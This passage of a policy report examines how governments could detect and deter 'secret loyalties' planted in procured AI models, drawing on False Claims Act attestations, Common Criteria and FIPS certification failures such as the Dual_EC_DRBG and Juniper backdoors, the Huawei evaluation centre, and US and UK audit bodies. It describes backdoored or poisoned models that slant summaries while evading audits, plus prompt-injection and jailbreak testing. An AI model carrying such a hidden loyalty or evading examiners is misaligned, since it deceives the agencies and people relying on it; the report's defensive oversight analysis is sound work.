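The government also pursues vendors over statements unrelated to how well a product works. In April 2026, IBM agreed to pay about $17 million over certifications to the government, in a case brought under an initiative on civil rights law (Ward & Berry, *DOJ Announces First FCA Settlement Secured Under its Civil Rights Fraud Initiative*, 2026). That is encouraging for an agency that wants vendors to take attestations seriously. But vendors may fear that the government will enforce the False Claims Act selectively, and Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update*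 (2026) observes that the administration uses the act to pursue its policy and political goals.

Rhombus Power sells AI software that it says predicts military attacks, and has a US military contract worth up to $200 million. Project On Government Oversight's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling 'Predictive' AI* reports that a former Rhombus vice president has accused the company in a lawsuit of misconduct intended to "falsely inflate" the capabilities of products sold overseas. Rhombus says an outside law firm found no evidence to corroborate his allegations. Exaggerated capabilities of the kind he alleges are easier to expose than a hidden loyalty, because the customer can compare the software's predictions with events.

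### The secure-software form

The federal government has already tried requiring software companies to sign a standard attestation. OMB memorandum M-22-18 introduced the requirement in September 2022, after several high-profile cyber incidents, and the White House approved a common form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Before using certain software, an agency had to obtain a signed statement from the producer that the producer followed listed development practices, including building software in secured environments, tracking where its components came from and checking it for vulnerabilities.

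On 23 January 2026, OMB rescinded the requirement in memorandum M-26-05. It called the process unproven and burdensome, and said that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments." OMB also said the policy had kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their needs and had failed to address insecure hardware (Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026)). Agencies may still use the form.

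The software-security group SAFECode disagreed about the burden. Its director, Lipner, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements and produce the supporting records as part of its normal work. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own framework. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster predicts more uncertainty for sellers now that each agency can ask for something different.

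OMB was probably right that the form did little to separate secure companies from careless ones. Defence suppliers had signed similar statements for years, and most of those that claimed compliance in the 2022 survey didn't meet the minimum. But the form gave every agency, without negotiation, a signed statement on which to base a fraud claim. It would have been more useful if it had required companies to attach the records that Lipner says they already produce.

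M-26-05 still allows an agency buying AI to write that kind of attestation into its own contract. The agency should do so carefully, since outside checks on the related cybersecurity rules have also become less certain. In summer 2026 the Defense Department paused and began reviewing the third-party assessments in its certification programme, according to Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026).

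### "This model contains no hidden objectives"

Suppose the vendor signs that sentence and the model turns out to be loyal to the foreign minister. The sentence is false, but whether the vendor is liable depends on what it knew:

| Who planted the loyalty | What the vendor knew | Likely result under the act |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign service, through public data | Nothing | Innocent error, no liability |
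| An employee working secretly for the minister | Nothing, apart from that employee | Probably innocent error |
| The same employee, after a colleague had reported unlogged training data | Management ignored the warning | Possibly reckless disregard |
| An executive | The executive who gave the order knew | Liable, if someone proves it |
| An official of the buying government, with the vendor's help | Both sides knew | Liable on paper, but the vendor may argue that the government knew what it was paying for |

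The second row is uncertain because courts often treat what employees know as what their company knows. The vendor would argue that this employee's knowledge shouldn't count because the employee was working against the company.

An executive's lie easily meets the act's definition but is the hardest case to prove. The government first has to find the loyalty, and the best audits miss many planted ones. It then has to rule out an accident, such as unbalanced training text, and link the loyalty to someone whose knowledge counts as the company's. Nobody outside xAI could do that for Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, even though the searches were publicly visible.

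The agency can cover innocent errors with a warranty in the contract, which makes the vendor responsible for a false claim whether or not it knew the claim was false. A vendor that warrants its model free of secret loyalties would owe a refund if the model had one, even if the vendor's own employee had deceived it. Vendors will want to add "to the best of our knowledge". The agency should resist, because those words remove most of the warranty's value and add little under the False Claims Act, where the agency has to prove knowledge anyway. If the vendor won't give an unlimited warranty, the agency could accept a cap on the refund.

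Mondaq warns that a contractor, such as a reseller, may have to certify facts about its AI supplier that it has no practical way to check. If it signs without asking any questions, the government could call that reckless. The agency would learn little about the model from the contractor's signature anyway, so it should get the attestation from the developer.

### What OMB's wording adds

M-26-04, OMB's memorandum on unbiased AI, calls compliance with its terms "material to contract eligibility and payment". A Mondaq article suggests that OMB chose this phrase to support cases under the False Claims Act. The phrase makes it harder for a vendor to argue that the requirement didn't matter to the government.

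The phrase helps only with materiality. The government must still prove that the statement was false and that the vendor knew, which are the hard parts of a case about a secret loyalty. The phrase does not help if the loyalty falls outside the memorandum's two principles or if the memorandum exempts the agency.

Any agency can write a better clause, such as one stating that it would not knowingly pay for a model trained to favour an undisclosed person, company or state, and that it will suspend payment if it finds one. After *Escobar*, the agency would also have to follow the clause. If it found such a model and kept paying because replacing it was inconvenient, the vendor would cite those payments in its defence.

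### Two attestations compared

The first of these two drafts is the kind a vendor might offer:

> To the best of our knowledge, this model contains no hidden objectives.

The second commits the vendor to particular facts:

> 1. The attached list names every dataset used in post-training, with its hash.
> 2. Two named employees approved each addition to that data, and the attached log records every approval.
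> 3. Nobody has changed the weights since the examiner's audit, and their hash is given below.
> 4. The examiner had all the access listed in the contract, and we refused none of its requests.
> 5. The heads of pre-training, post-training and security have each stated in writing that they know of no undisclosed training or instruction meant to favour any person, company or state.

A senior officer would sign the second version and repeat it with each invoice, so that the statement stays current.

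| Statement | How someone could show it false |
|---|---|
| No hidden objectives | An examiner finds the loyalty, and investigators show that the vendor knew of it |
| Datasets | Replaying post-training gives different weights, or an employee produces a dataset missing from the list |
| Approvals | A named approver denies approving an entry, or the log doesn't match a hash sent to the agency earlier |
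| Weights | The running file, or the copy in escrow, has a different hash |
| Audit access | The examiner's own notes record a refusal |
| Managers' statements | An email shows that one of the managers knew |

Like LOGZONE's score, each fact in the second version is something that someone can check without knowing how to detect hidden objectives. The statement about audit access is the strongest, because the vendor can hardly claim to have been mistaken about whether it refused the examiner, and a refusal is worth knowing about even if the model has no hidden objectives.

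The second version can be true in every detail even if the model is disloyal, because a listed dataset may be poisoned. The records could also be forged. In August 2026 an appeals board found that a contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute (Robles 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*). The agency should therefore compare the logs with the hashes it received during training.

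A mismatch between the attestation and the vendor's records might also have an innocent cause, such as a clerk who forgot to log a file. The contract should explain why each attested fact matters to payment, or a court may dismiss a missing log entry as trivial. The agency could also ask for a general statement that the system has no secret loyalties, without a qualifier such as "to the best of our knowledge." This adds no expense, and an executive who has planted a loyalty would have to lie to sign it.

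### Exposure on a $200 million contract

Suppose the agency's contract is worth $200 million over five years, and the vendor bills it in 60 equal monthly invoices. Inflation raises the penalty per claim from time to time, so assume a round $25,000. If the agency pays the full price before discovering the lie, and a court decides that a disloyal model was worth nothing, the vendor owes:

3 × $200 million + 60 × $25,000 = $601.5 million

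This is the theoretical ceiling, and the penalties make up only 0.25% of it. They matter more when a vendor sends many small invoices.

The likely sum is much lower. If analysts discover the missing intercepts after nine months, the agency will have paid $30 million. The vendor would argue that most summaries were good and that the agency lost only part of what it paid for. Most companies also settle. Half of ILC's $13 million settlement was restitution, so the company paid twice the government's stated loss instead of three times. Hogan Lovells concludes from recent settlements that the Justice Department doesn't expect to recover everything.

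| Outcome | Government's loss | Multiplier | Vendor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole contract paid, model judged worthless | $200 million | 3, plus penalties | $601.5 million |
| Discovered after nine months, model judged worthless at trial | $30 million | 3, plus penalties | $90.2 million |
| Same loss, but the vendor settles | $30 million | 2 | $60 million |
| Vendor settles, model judged worth a fifth less than the price | $6 million | 2 | $12 million |
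| Vendor deceived by its own employee | Any | – | Nothing under the act, though a warranty could require a refund |

The $12 million outcome is close to the largest cybersecurity settlement so far. A whistleblower would receive between $1.8 million and $3.6 million of it, which may be enough to persuade an engineer to risk their career.

Liability may not deter an executive. If there is a 10% chance that anyone ever proves the lie, a $12 million settlement has an expected cost of $1.2 million, or 0.6% of the contract price. Someone who wants control over what an intelligence agency reads would probably accept that gladly, especially since the company would normally pay. The agency can raise the expected cost more by improving the chance of proof than by asking for harsher penalties, which already reach $601.5 million in theory. At a 50% chance of proof, the same settlement would cost the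 vendor $6 million on average.

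## What happened under Common Criteria and FIPS 140

A government can require a certificate from someone who has tested the product instead of relying on the vendor's signature. Governments have bought firewalls, smart cards and encryption software this way for more than 20 years. The two main schemes are Common Criteria and FIPS 140. Common Criteria is an international standard for the security of computer products. FIPS 140 is a North American standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and handle keys. Laboratories under these schemes catch many ordinary mistakes, but they have also passed chips with serious accidental flaws, and FIPS 140 once favoured a random-number generator that probably had a backdoor.

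### How a product gets its certificate

Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes Common Criteria from the viewpoint of a former evaluator at an accredited US laboratory. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) sets out much the same procedure:

1. The vendor writes a security target, which lists the product's security functions and draws a boundary around the parts that the evaluation will cover.
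2. The vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory.
3. The laboratory sets up the product from the vendor's own manual, tests the claims in the security target and looks for vulnerabilities.
4. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which more than 30 countries recognise.

Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, show how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product and its documents. A plus sign means the evaluation also met some stricter requirements. The United States has dropped these levels, and its laboratories instead test every product of one type against the same protection profile, a published list of requirements. In those evaluations, the search for vulnerabilities assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public information, unlike a foreign intelligence service.

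FIPS 140 has four security levels and a similar procedure. A laboratory tests the module and reports to a programme that NIST runs with a Canadian agency. The tests include checking whether the module's algorithms give the right outputs. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the laboratory must pay a fee before the programme starts its review.

Governments require certificates because, as Patel puts it, an agency buying a router can't practically audit its internals. One evaluation can serve every buyer, though it may take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The United States requires certification for products it buys for national security systems, so vendors have a strong reason to get certified but little reason to want a difficult test.

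### A random-number generator with a possible backdoor

Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST made it a standard. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. From a secret number s, it calculates:

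output = x(sQ), minus 2 of its 32 bytes

next secret number = x(sP)

Here x means a point's first coordinate. Suppose whoever chose the points P and Q set P = dQ and kept the number d. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, so that person can use one output to compute the next secret number and predict everything that follows. This requires trying at most 65,536 values for the two missing bytes. As far as is publicly known, nobody without d can do this.

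Shumow and Ferguson described the attack in 2007. Members of a standards committee had already discussed the risk, according to *Dual EC DRBG*, an archived encyclopedia article. The standard let companies choose their own points, but Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) quotes a clause that required the official points for any product seeking FIPS 140-2 certification. A company that replaced the suspicious points would have lost its certificate. The backdoor relied on products calculating Dual_EC_DRBG correctly, so a laboratory could not rule it out by confirming that they did.

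Juniper Networks, a network equipment maker, added the generator in 2008 to ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen devices for encrypted connections. It used its own Q. In slides from December 2013, one of the standard's listed authors said that, as far as he knew, nobody had used their own Q. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015), that Juniper could have derived Q from an ordinary English phrase to show that nobody had chosen it to fit a secret d. Green found no evidence that Juniper did this.

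Juniper said its customers were safe because ScreenOS passed its random numbers through a second generator, approved under FIPS 140, before using them. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that by default the approved generator never ran. Its loop stopped once a counter passed 31, and an earlier step had already set the counter to 32. The FIPS checks for repeated output were inside the same loop, so they never ran either. In the 2008 release, the random value that the device sent at the start of each connection also grew from 20 bytes to 32, which is more than the roughly 26 bytes an attacker needs.

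Nobody has established whether Juniper's staff made these changes deliberately, or whether anyone held the d for Juniper's Q. An intruder later deliberately replaced Juniper's Q with another one. In December 2015, when the underlying weakness had existed for seven years, Juniper announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. Outside researchers then worked out what the code did.

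Checkoway and colleagues put their own Q into a device's software to demonstrate the attack. The device tested its generator against stored answers, so they changed those too.

ScreenOS is the closest precedent here for a secret loyalty. The devices worked normally for their owners while giving a hidden advantage to anyone who knew one secret number. The intruder only had to change who could exploit the existing design, rather than build a backdoor. Someone else might be able to redirect a loyalty planted for one principal just as easily.

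### Accidents in certified chips

The certified chips below had flaws that nobody appears to have planted.

| Case | Certificate | Flaw | Time before disclosure | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's citizen cards | Common Criteria EAL4+ for the chip; FIPS 140-2 Level 2 for the card | Predictable secret keys | About five years | Bernstein, Chang and other academics |
| ROCA, in Infineon chips | Common Criteria, at high assurance levels | Secret keys with a pattern that attackers could exploit | At least five years | Nemec and colleagues |
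| TPM-Fail, in an STMicroelectronics chip | Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 | The time taken to sign data revealed the key | At least a year | Moghimi and colleagues |
| EUCLEAK, in Infineon chips | Common Criteria, at the top two levels of vulnerability analysis | Electromagnetic signals during signing revealed the key | 14 years | Thomas Roche of NinjaLab |

Taiwan's smart cards let citizens file taxes and deal with government offices online. Each card generated an RSA key, whose public part is the product of two secret prime numbers. If two cards share a prime, anyone can find it by calculating the greatest common divisor of their public keys, then divide to get the other primes. Bernstein, Chang and colleagues did this for about 3 million public keys in 45 minutes on one computer (*Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, 2013). They broke 103 keys, 46 of which shared a single prime.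 The primes had such obvious patterns that the researchers could guess others and break 81 more keys.

The chip's random-number generator sometimes got stuck repeating a few digits. The card's software could check for obvious failures, but only in its "FIPS mode". The issuing authority estimated that, through human error, it had issued about 10,000 cards in the other mode. According to the SmartFacts researchers' website, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, the validators knew that the unsafe mode existed but certified the card anyway, noting that the certificate applied only in FIPS mode.

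Testing a few cards would probably not have exposed the problem. The researchers broke 184 of about 2.09 million distinct keys of the affected length, or about 1 in 11,000. A laboratory that picked 1,000 of those keys at random would have had a 92% chance of missing all the broken ones.

The ROCA vulnerability shows how hard it can be to find out who has a flawed component. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) recount in *sec-certs* that an Austrian warning in June 2017 named two affected products and the company that built them, but not Infineon, which made the chip. Estonia's national identity cards used a different Infineon chip with the same faulty software library. The Estonian government didn't learn of the problem until early September, shortly before elections with online voting.

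In both TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK, the chips produced valid signatures, but small variations during the calculation leaked the secret key. *TPM-FAIL* (2019) reports that a remote attacker could extract keys by timing signatures from a chip certified as secure against such leaks. EUCLEAK requires physical access to the device, such as a YubiKey that someone uses to log in.

The EUCLEAK flaw went undetected through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, according to a passage from the research quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security (2024). Even if each evaluation had only a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would be about 0.02% if they were independent. The laboratories more likely shared a blind spot or reused earlier results.

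### Why the evaluations missed them

The boundary the vendor set for the evaluation explains some of the failures. Taiwan's certificates excluded the unsafe mode but didn't stop anyone from using it. The authority that certified the chip said the card's software developer "shall" further process the random numbers, but could not enforce this. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could never connect a device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested that connection. A buyer who saw only the word "certified" would not have known about these limits.

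The Dual_EC_DRBG generator was inside the boundary, and the test checked whether the product followed the standard. Such a test can expose a programmer's mistake but not sabotage of the standard itself. To detect that, someone had to ask who chose the standard's constants and what else those people might know.

Secrecy made the chip flaws harder to find. Common Criteria laboratories don't publish their full technical reports, and Infineon kept its library's design secret. To understand the library, Roche first had to find a similar chip in a product that let him run his own programs. But openness isn't enough by itself. Juniper adopted Dual_EC_DRBG even though its formula was public and Shumow and Ferguson had warned about it a year earlier.

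The TPM-Fail paper blames an evaluation process that hadn't kept up with new attacks and calls for one that evolves continuously. Certificates also go out of date. Each one covers a specific version, so a customer who installs a security patch may no longer be running the certified version, while a customer who skips the patch keeps the known flaw. Vendors can extend a certificate to minor updates, but these extensions can be slow or weak. Janovsky and colleagues found a product that was certified with three publicly known flaws, which a maintenance update fixed three years later. Another vendor apparently left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual to keep customers from turning it on.

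### Flaws across 5,356 certificates

The sec-certs project automatically matches Common Criteria certificates with the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 certificates and linked 362 of them (6.8%) to at least one known vulnerability. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification.

The true share is probably higher than 6.8%. The software could match only 684 certificates to a product in the database, and a missing match doesn't mean the product is safe. When the researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand, 89% were correct. The project also counts flaws in any part of a product, including parts outside the boundary the vendor chose, which may be unfair to the laboratory but is closer to what a buyer cares about.

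Defenders of certification can reply that a list of known flaws reveals little about the flaws laboratories prevented. Patel gives examples of errors that evaluators catch. A vendor may claim its device supports 12 combinations of encryption methods when it supports nine, or a device may accept a certificate chain that the evaluator deliberately broke. Patel doesn't estimate how often this happens. Vendors also fix some mistakes before the evaluation because they know which tests are coming, and a count of certified products wouldn't show those fixes.

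The sec-certs data offer some support for this defence. Janovsky and colleagues correlated assurance levels with the vulnerabilities found while certificates were valid. Higher levels tended to go with less severe vulnerabilities. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation with severity was −0.28 for EAL and −0.34 for the level of vulnerability analysis. But the correlation between EAL and the number of vulnerabilities was only −0.02, too small to distinguish from chance.

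These figures don't prove that stricter evaluation made the products safer, because vendors tend to seek different levels for different kinds of product. They also include no comparison with uncertified products. The analysis excludes smart cards because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database, so the figures can't show how well evaluation works for chips like those in Taiwan or Estonia. To test evaluation experimentally, researchers would need to submit products with planted flaws to laboratories without telling them about the flaws, much as an agency could test an AI examiner with planted loyalties.

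### The move to FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 has replaced FIPS 140-2 for new validations. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could use modules with active FIPS 140-2 certificates in new systems. The certificates were then due to move to a "Historical List", which doesn't mean that anyone has found a flaw in the modules. Allison notes in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that the old modules keep running, but that under NIST's guidance agencies should not include historical modules in new purchases.

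According to the security company Encryption Consulting, the new standard follows an international one and adds tests for non-invasive attacks at its higher levels. These attacks include timing measurements like those used in TPM-Fail. The change is worthwhile, but Common Criteria laboratories were already looking for such leaks when they passed the chips later found vulnerable to EUCLEAK. Testing can also be slow. The sec-certs *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) lists 231 modules under test on 1 May, including one that had been on the list since August 2024.

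### What would carry over to AI models

For its summarising model, the agency should write the boundary itself and include everything on the signed list that defines the approved version. Patel recommends that certified devices have a command that reports whether they are still in the configuration the laboratory tested. Hardware attestation could report this for an AI model. The server should also refuse to run in any other configuration, because Taiwan's unsafe mode showed that a note on the certificate would not be enough.

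Checkoway and colleagues easily replaced a device's stored answers, which is another reason to keep test material away from the vendor. Agencies should also use examiners with different methods, because eighty audits by people who all trust the same scanner might provide little more assurance than one.

If someone found a secret loyalty in a model, an agency could use a public register of base models to check within minutes whether its own model came from the same weights, provided vendors had declared their base models honestly. Sec-certs traced the ROCA flaw in a similar way, linking 16 certificates to it directly and finding another 119 that referred to the products those certificates covered.

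Taiwanese officials initially revoked only the certificates that shared a prime, even though the shared primes proved that the generator was broken. They began tracing the rest of the batch after the researchers had broken more keys. If an examiner finds that a model protects one foreign minister, an agency that only adds his name to a filter would be making the same mistake. It should stop relying on that model and on any others from the same training process until investigators know how the loyalty got in.

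The list of correct behaviours is the main part of these evaluations that doesn't carry over to AI. A laboratory can check a cipher because a given message and key have one correct result. Patel explains that an evaluator works through a list of such claims one at a time, but a machine-learning component follows a learned function that nobody can list in full. It isn't clear what a security requirement for such a component should be.

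The cases above suggest this is a serious weakness. Taiwan's cards, ROCA and Dual_EC_DRBG all failed in generating random numbers or keys, where a huge range of outputs is acceptable. In TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK, the output was correct and the leak was elsewhere. So even in cryptography, these flaws survived where comparing outputs with a list of right answers couldn't expose them. A two-page summary of a night's intercepts also has many acceptable versions, and one that leaves out three items about the minister may look like any of the others.

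An agency can still write narrower requirements. For example, it could use the audit's matched packets and require that the model omit items about the foreign minister at most 5 percentage points more often than items about other ministers. But this would still test only conformity to the stated requirement, and a model could pass while protecting someone else.

Patel observes that Common Criteria evaluators learn far more than the word "certified" conveys, including which requirements they tested thoroughly and which they barely tested. A certificate for an AI model should therefore give the main contents of the examiner's report, including the detection rate.

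## Who can do the checking for a government

Throughout the agency's audit, the examiner has been an unnamed specialist with access to the weights, the training records and the secret intercepts. No public body has everything this job requires:

1. A legal right to see the weights and training records. A vendor that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it when the questions become awkward.
2. Enough computing power to run the model and replay parts of its training.
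3. Specialists with security clearances, since realistic tests of the summarising model need real intercepts or close imitations.
4. Independence from the vendor, including its money.
5. Independence from the officials who use the model, because one of them might be its principal.
6. Power to block a purchase.

### The American centre

The obvious candidate in the United States is a small office within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes its core work as testing for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, but a model that leaves three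 intercepts out of a summary poses none of these risks.

The centre has better access than an ordinary customer. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions helps show what a model can do at its most dangerous, but agencies will use different versions. The announcement doesn't mention access to training records, and companies take part voluntarily.

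The centre is short of money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives its funding for fiscal 2026 as $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the total to about $15 million. The upper levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* cost several million dollars a year. If auditing one company cost $3 million a year, five companies would use up the whole $15 million. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

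The centre also has little protection from politics. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Transformer reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. In November two anonymous former officials said that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. But if the centre found that a model was secretly loyal to someone in the White House, that person's colleagues might be among the first to hear about it.

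Nobody has to act on the centre's findings, either. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days after the centre had apparently tested at least one of them, but Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. An agency that can't read the framework can't tell whether a test covers secret loyalties.

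### What the DeepSeek evaluation tested

The centre's best-known public work is its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025. The evaluation compared them with American models on ability, cost, security and political slant.

The security tests covered two weaknesses. In agent hijacking, a tester hides malicious instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as an email, and checks whether the model follows them. In jailbreaking, the tester uses known tricks to get the model to answer harmful requests. DeepSeek's models did much worse than the American ones on both. To test for political slant, the centre asked questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and counted how often the answers repeated the party's misleading narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated them more often than the American ones.

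None of the published tests searched for a hidden trigger. The hijacking and jailbreaking tests measured how easily an outsider could misuse the models, and the political questions measured general bias. Two months earlier, the administration's AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of foreign AI to consider possible backdoors. The weights were already public, so the centre had the access it needed to run trigger scanners, or to give the models matched packets like the agency's and compare how they treated Chinese and other officials.

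### Other public bodies

The AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) opened in 2023 and helps protect AI systems from foreign attackers. Its staffing and budget aren't public. It has cleared specialists, and the NSA probably knows more about foreign intelligence services' methods than any civilian body. But the NSA also collects intercepts, so it could easily be the buyer of the summarising model.

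The Defense Department has a similar conflict. Its main AI office, renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, supports the military's Maven Smart System and aims for an "SI-First" military, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The office's head reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also sits on the president's Super Intelligence Force. An office whose job is to spread AI through the military has a reason to want audits to find no problems. The department's director of operational testing is more independent, reporting to Congress as well as to the secretary, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the testing office's staff in 2025.

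DARPA and IARPA are research agencies that fund new methods, as IARPA did with TrojAI, but examining a particular purchase isn't their job. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that such agencies recruit three programme managers, one each for detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling AI systems in use. They also want the government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies attack AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms try to poison frontier models. The poisoning exercises would be especially useful because they would measure how much poison gets past a company's real defences.

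The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. It has thousands of staff, but few could examine a neural network. It has a legal right to agencies' records and can often see a contractor's records about a particular contract. A developer could argue that this access doesn't cover records of how it trained a model for the general public.

Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than the American centre. Associated Press reports that the American budget is one-eighth of the British one, which would put the British budget at about $80 million. Transformer reports that the institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. It also notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The institute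 has no regulatory powers, and it is close to the government it serves, as its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. For an American agency, though, one advantage of a British examiner is that it has less reason than an American one to overlook a loyalty to an American official.

The table gives a rough judgment of how each body meets the six needs.

| Body | Right to weights and training records | Computing power | Cleared specialists | Independent of the vendor | Independent of the model's users | Can block a purchase |
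|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | No, voluntary access | Limited | Some | Mostly, but relies on goodwill | No | No |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Only by contract or agreement | Probably ample | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps, for national security systems |
| Defense Department testers | Only by contract | Probably ample | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not directly |
| DARPA and IARPA | No | Yes, for research | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
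| GAO | Partly, through contract records | Little | Few in this field | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No, voluntary access | Better than CAISSI | Some | Mostly, but relies on goodwill | Yes, for US buyers | No |

The bodies with the most skill and secrecy are too close to the users, and the one with the most independence would have to hire almost all of its specialists. An agency could combine these bodies, for example by having GAO choose the tests, NSA specialists run them, and GAO receive the results. GAO would then need enough expertise to notice if the specialists left something out.

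### Britain's Huawei centre

Governments have some experience of using a permanent body to check a supplier they didn't fully trust. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, under an agreement with the British government. British phone networks already used Huawei's equipment, and the government wanted someone to check it for weaknesses that China or anyone else could exploit.

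Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who had to hold high-level British security clearances. They could read the source code of Huawei's products, which its ordinary customers couldn't. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then created an oversight board, led by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, with members from the government, the phone companies and Huawei. The board published annual reports, and outside auditors checked whether the centre was free of interference from Huawei's headquarters.

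The centre's hardest technical problem resembled that of showing that a model's weights came from a particular training run. The staff could examine Huawei's source code, but the phone networks ran binaries, the files that a program called a compiler produces from source code and that a machine runs. Huawei had built those binaries itself. To confirm that they came from the source code the staff had examined, the centre had to compile that code again and get the same binaries.

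The British centre that examined Huawei's code often couldn't confirm that it matched the software Huawei supplied. Compiling the same code twice can produce different files if, for example, the compiler records the date or the name of a folder. Huawei also controlled its build process poorly, which made it hard to reproduce. When the files differed, the examiners couldn't easily tell whether the cause was harmless or someone had added code. In 2018, nearly eight years after the centre opened, its oversight board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with the risks to national security. The next year the board reported that the attempt to match the files had exposed wider faults in how Huawei built its software.

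These reports identified specific defects for phone companies to fix or work around, and Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on improving its software engineering. The 2019 report attributed the defects to poor engineering, not Chinese state interference. In July 2020 the government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove what they had by 2027, but the reports didn't lead directly to this ban. The government's stated reason was new American sanctions, which would force Huawei to change its chip supply, making its future products harder to vet.

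Huawei paid the centre under an arrangement similar to the one that produced false reports in Gujarat, but the centre still criticised Huawei severely. Security clearances and a government-led oversight board probably made that easier. An AI vendor could also pay for an examiner, provided somebody else appoints the staff and publishes the results.

The AI examiner would have a harder job than Huawei's examiner, because it is more difficult to trace weights back to a training run than to match a binary to its source code.

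### Who looks for loyalty to the government itself?

The Huawei centre's overseers wanted it to find anything that served Beijing. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary by the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues mainly that an examiner employed by the US government may be much less eager to find a model that serves the president.

The foundation expects executive agencies to look for models that favour an AI company or a foreign state, because those agencies would be the victims. They have no incentive to look for a model that favours the executive branch. The executive can also pressure developers in many ways. The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them in 2025. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, and other parts of the executive enforce antitrust law and decide which products are secure enough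 for agencies to buy.

A developer could build a loyalty into a model without any official ordering it. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that companies in heavily regulated industries learn to anticipate what their regulator wants, and a developer whose government business depends on an evaluation would do the same. It calls evaluation "dual-use" because the access that lets a government verify a model also lets it shape the model.

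As precedent, the commentary cites the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts that officials considered misinformation. Two lower courts concluded that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. The case shows that officials of either party may pressure technology companies. But it involved public posts, and the people who wrote them could see that they had been removed, while someone reading a slanted summary might never know it was slanted.

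An examiner with read-only access to a model's weights can influence the model only through what the company does with the results. This does happen, and the NIST announcement lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the testing agreements. Most of those improvements are presumably worthwhile, such as closing a security hole. But an official could also complain that a model is unfair to the president, and the company could quietly retrain it to serve him.

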